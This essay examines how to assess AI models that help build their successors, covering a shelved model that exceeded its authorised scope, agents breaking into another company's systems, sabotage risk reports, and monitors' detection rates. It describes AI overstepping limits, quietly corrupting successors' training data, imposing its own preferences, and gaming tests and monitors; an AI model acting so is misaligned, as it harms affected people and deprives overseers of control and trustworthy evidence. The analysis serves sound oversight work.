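In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This was a failure of fidelity. A model that does more than its instructions permit doesn't lack ability, and more ability would give it more ways to overstep them. If people had compared Astra with earlier models only on coding and mathematics, they would have had no reason to hold it back.

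The case is encouraging because the developer found the fault before release and acted on it. It is less reassuring about Astra's possible work as a builder, since the company could still use a model in its research after withholding it from the public. Suppose developers ask such a model to improve how the town's hospital system schedules appointments. If it also edits the file that defines which payments the system may make, because this would make scheduling easier, it has gone beyond its scope, and the change may affect patients who never use the model.

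OpenAI has restricted internal work as well. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, not only at the end. In August it confined Astra to more secure research environments because the model might have dangerous hacking skills. During the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Developers who restrict one builder may therefore give its work to another, which they also need to have assessed.

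### Risk reports

Anthropic also writes risk reports, which argue that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Some of them deal with sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the first sabotage report, which concluded that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes".

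That definition includes harm through a successor. If the first hospital system quietly corrupts the training data for the second, it has contributed to whatever the second does later, even if its own behaviour looks perfect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

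METR (2026) also reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version, and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report from the same month.

That report, from February 2026, included a section on the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. It relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

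METR also objected to the argument itself, which concentrated on the point at which AI could do all the research. AI could speed up research a great deal before then, and METR thought this might be dangerous too. Even if people still make every important decision, they have half as long to examine each successor if they have to make twice as many decisions each month.

By the time these criticisms appeared, there was also a newer model, Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so those claims didn't apply to the newer model.

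In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is below 2, but a reader of the public version would probably have imagined a lower number.

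METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

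These two judgements are compatible, because the threshold is only about speed, while the risk also depends on what the models are trying to do and how well people supervise them. Such a threshold is useful mainly because it gives developers good reason to examine a model's fidelity much more closely once the model doubles the speed of research. Crossing it isn't evidence that the model's fidelity is poor.

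### What a safety case would have to include

The safety case is a more demanding kind of assessment that comes from industries in which failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to state a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, rather than leave readers to interpret a set of test results.

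*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends this to development, which it takes to include designing and training a system as well as adding safeguards. The paper was written mainly for internal deployment. Development is the right stage at which to assess a seed AI, because it can do damage before anyone deploys the target.

A safety case for the target AI should therefore cover the AI that helped to make it. Suppose developers test a new hospital system that another AI helped to build, and systems without a dangerous goal always pass the tests. If the builder was faithful, the system has a 1% chance of having a dangerous goal, and the tests would catch 90% of such systems. If the builder was unfaithful, the chance of a dangerous goal is 50%, and the tests would catch only 20% of such systems, because the builder knows the tests and has prepared the system to pass them.

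A safety case that takes the builder's fidelity for granted would put the risk, after a pass, at

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose the developers admit that there is a 3% chance that the builder was unfaithful. The chance that the system is dangerous and passes is

0.97 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.013,

and almost every system passes, so the risk is about 1.3%. It is 13 times as high as the first estimate, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the small chance of a bad builder. The developers could lower it by learning more about the builder or by using tests that the builder has never seen. Running more of the tests it already knows would help much less.

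### Rules and monitors for the builder

Anthropic also tries to influence how Claude behaves when it helps to build other models. The company describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude in a document it calls a constitution. Under one of the document's rules, Claude should shape other models as the people responsible intend and keep its own preferences out of them.

This rule is a sensible way to specify fidelity, and it applies even to preferences that seem harmless or admirable. Suppose Claude thinks the town's hospital spends too little on elderly patients, the town disagrees, and Claude quietly adds some training examples that favour those patients. People may later approve of the result, but they will no longer know who decided it. If the rule made an exception for good preferences, assessing the builder would again require answering the whole question of friendliness.

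However, an unfaithful model could recite the rule and ignore it. Even a faithful model could break the rule unknowingly, because a teacher model can pass on a preference to its student through lists of numbers unrelated to the preference.

So developers also need to watch what the builder does. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time on its most heavily used internal platform alone. An online monitor examined all their actions before they took effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about 21,000 of the roughly one billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of the most serious.

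Business Today reports that about one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read roughly one in every one to two million through this process.

Monitoring on this scale should be good at catching obvious misconduct, such as an agent trying to break into another company's systems. The rate of one in 47,000 is harder to interpret, because it measures how often the monitor flagged a decision, not how often it should have. Suppose an agent corrupts a successor's training data in one decision in a million. That would be about 1,000 corrupt decisions a month, and if the monitor caught half, 500 would get through. If each corrupt example looked like an ordinary appointment-scheduling problem, the monitor would probably catch far fewer.

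Anthropic also published how much computing power it devotes to safety. In one week in July, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and 12% of the computing power used for the part that AI itself carried out. The company warns that the measure is imperfect because some safety research needs a lot of human thought and not much computing.

### Letting outsiders in

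Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models they are assessing. In September, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. Their access to its processes, systems and data would be comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. An evaluator with that much access could examine a builder while it worked instead of waiting for a finished report.

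Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says that METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were separate from this scheme and that the work began well before the commitment. He thinks the work illustrates why embedded evaluators are a good idea (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and say which of its conclusions depended on it. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that a full account of what caused the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could also help other companies go faster.

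The second reason is serious, because publishing a detailed assessment of a builder could increase the danger it describes if the assessment explains how to make better builders. But if the details are withheld, the public has to trust METR, much as a judge with a veto has to trust the system that predicts the outcome. METR has some advantages as an intermediary. It took no payment from Anthropic for this work, although it accepted free use of the models, and it has publicly disagreed with the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

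When METR reviewed the pilot sabotage report in 2025, it also said that its methods at that time would not have held up against a developer who was trying to game the review. An outside evaluator who relies on data that a company selects can catch a weak argument, as METR did in February 2026, but would find it much harder to notice that a file is missing. And if AI agents prepare the data for the company, the evaluator may be relying on the builder AI without knowing it.
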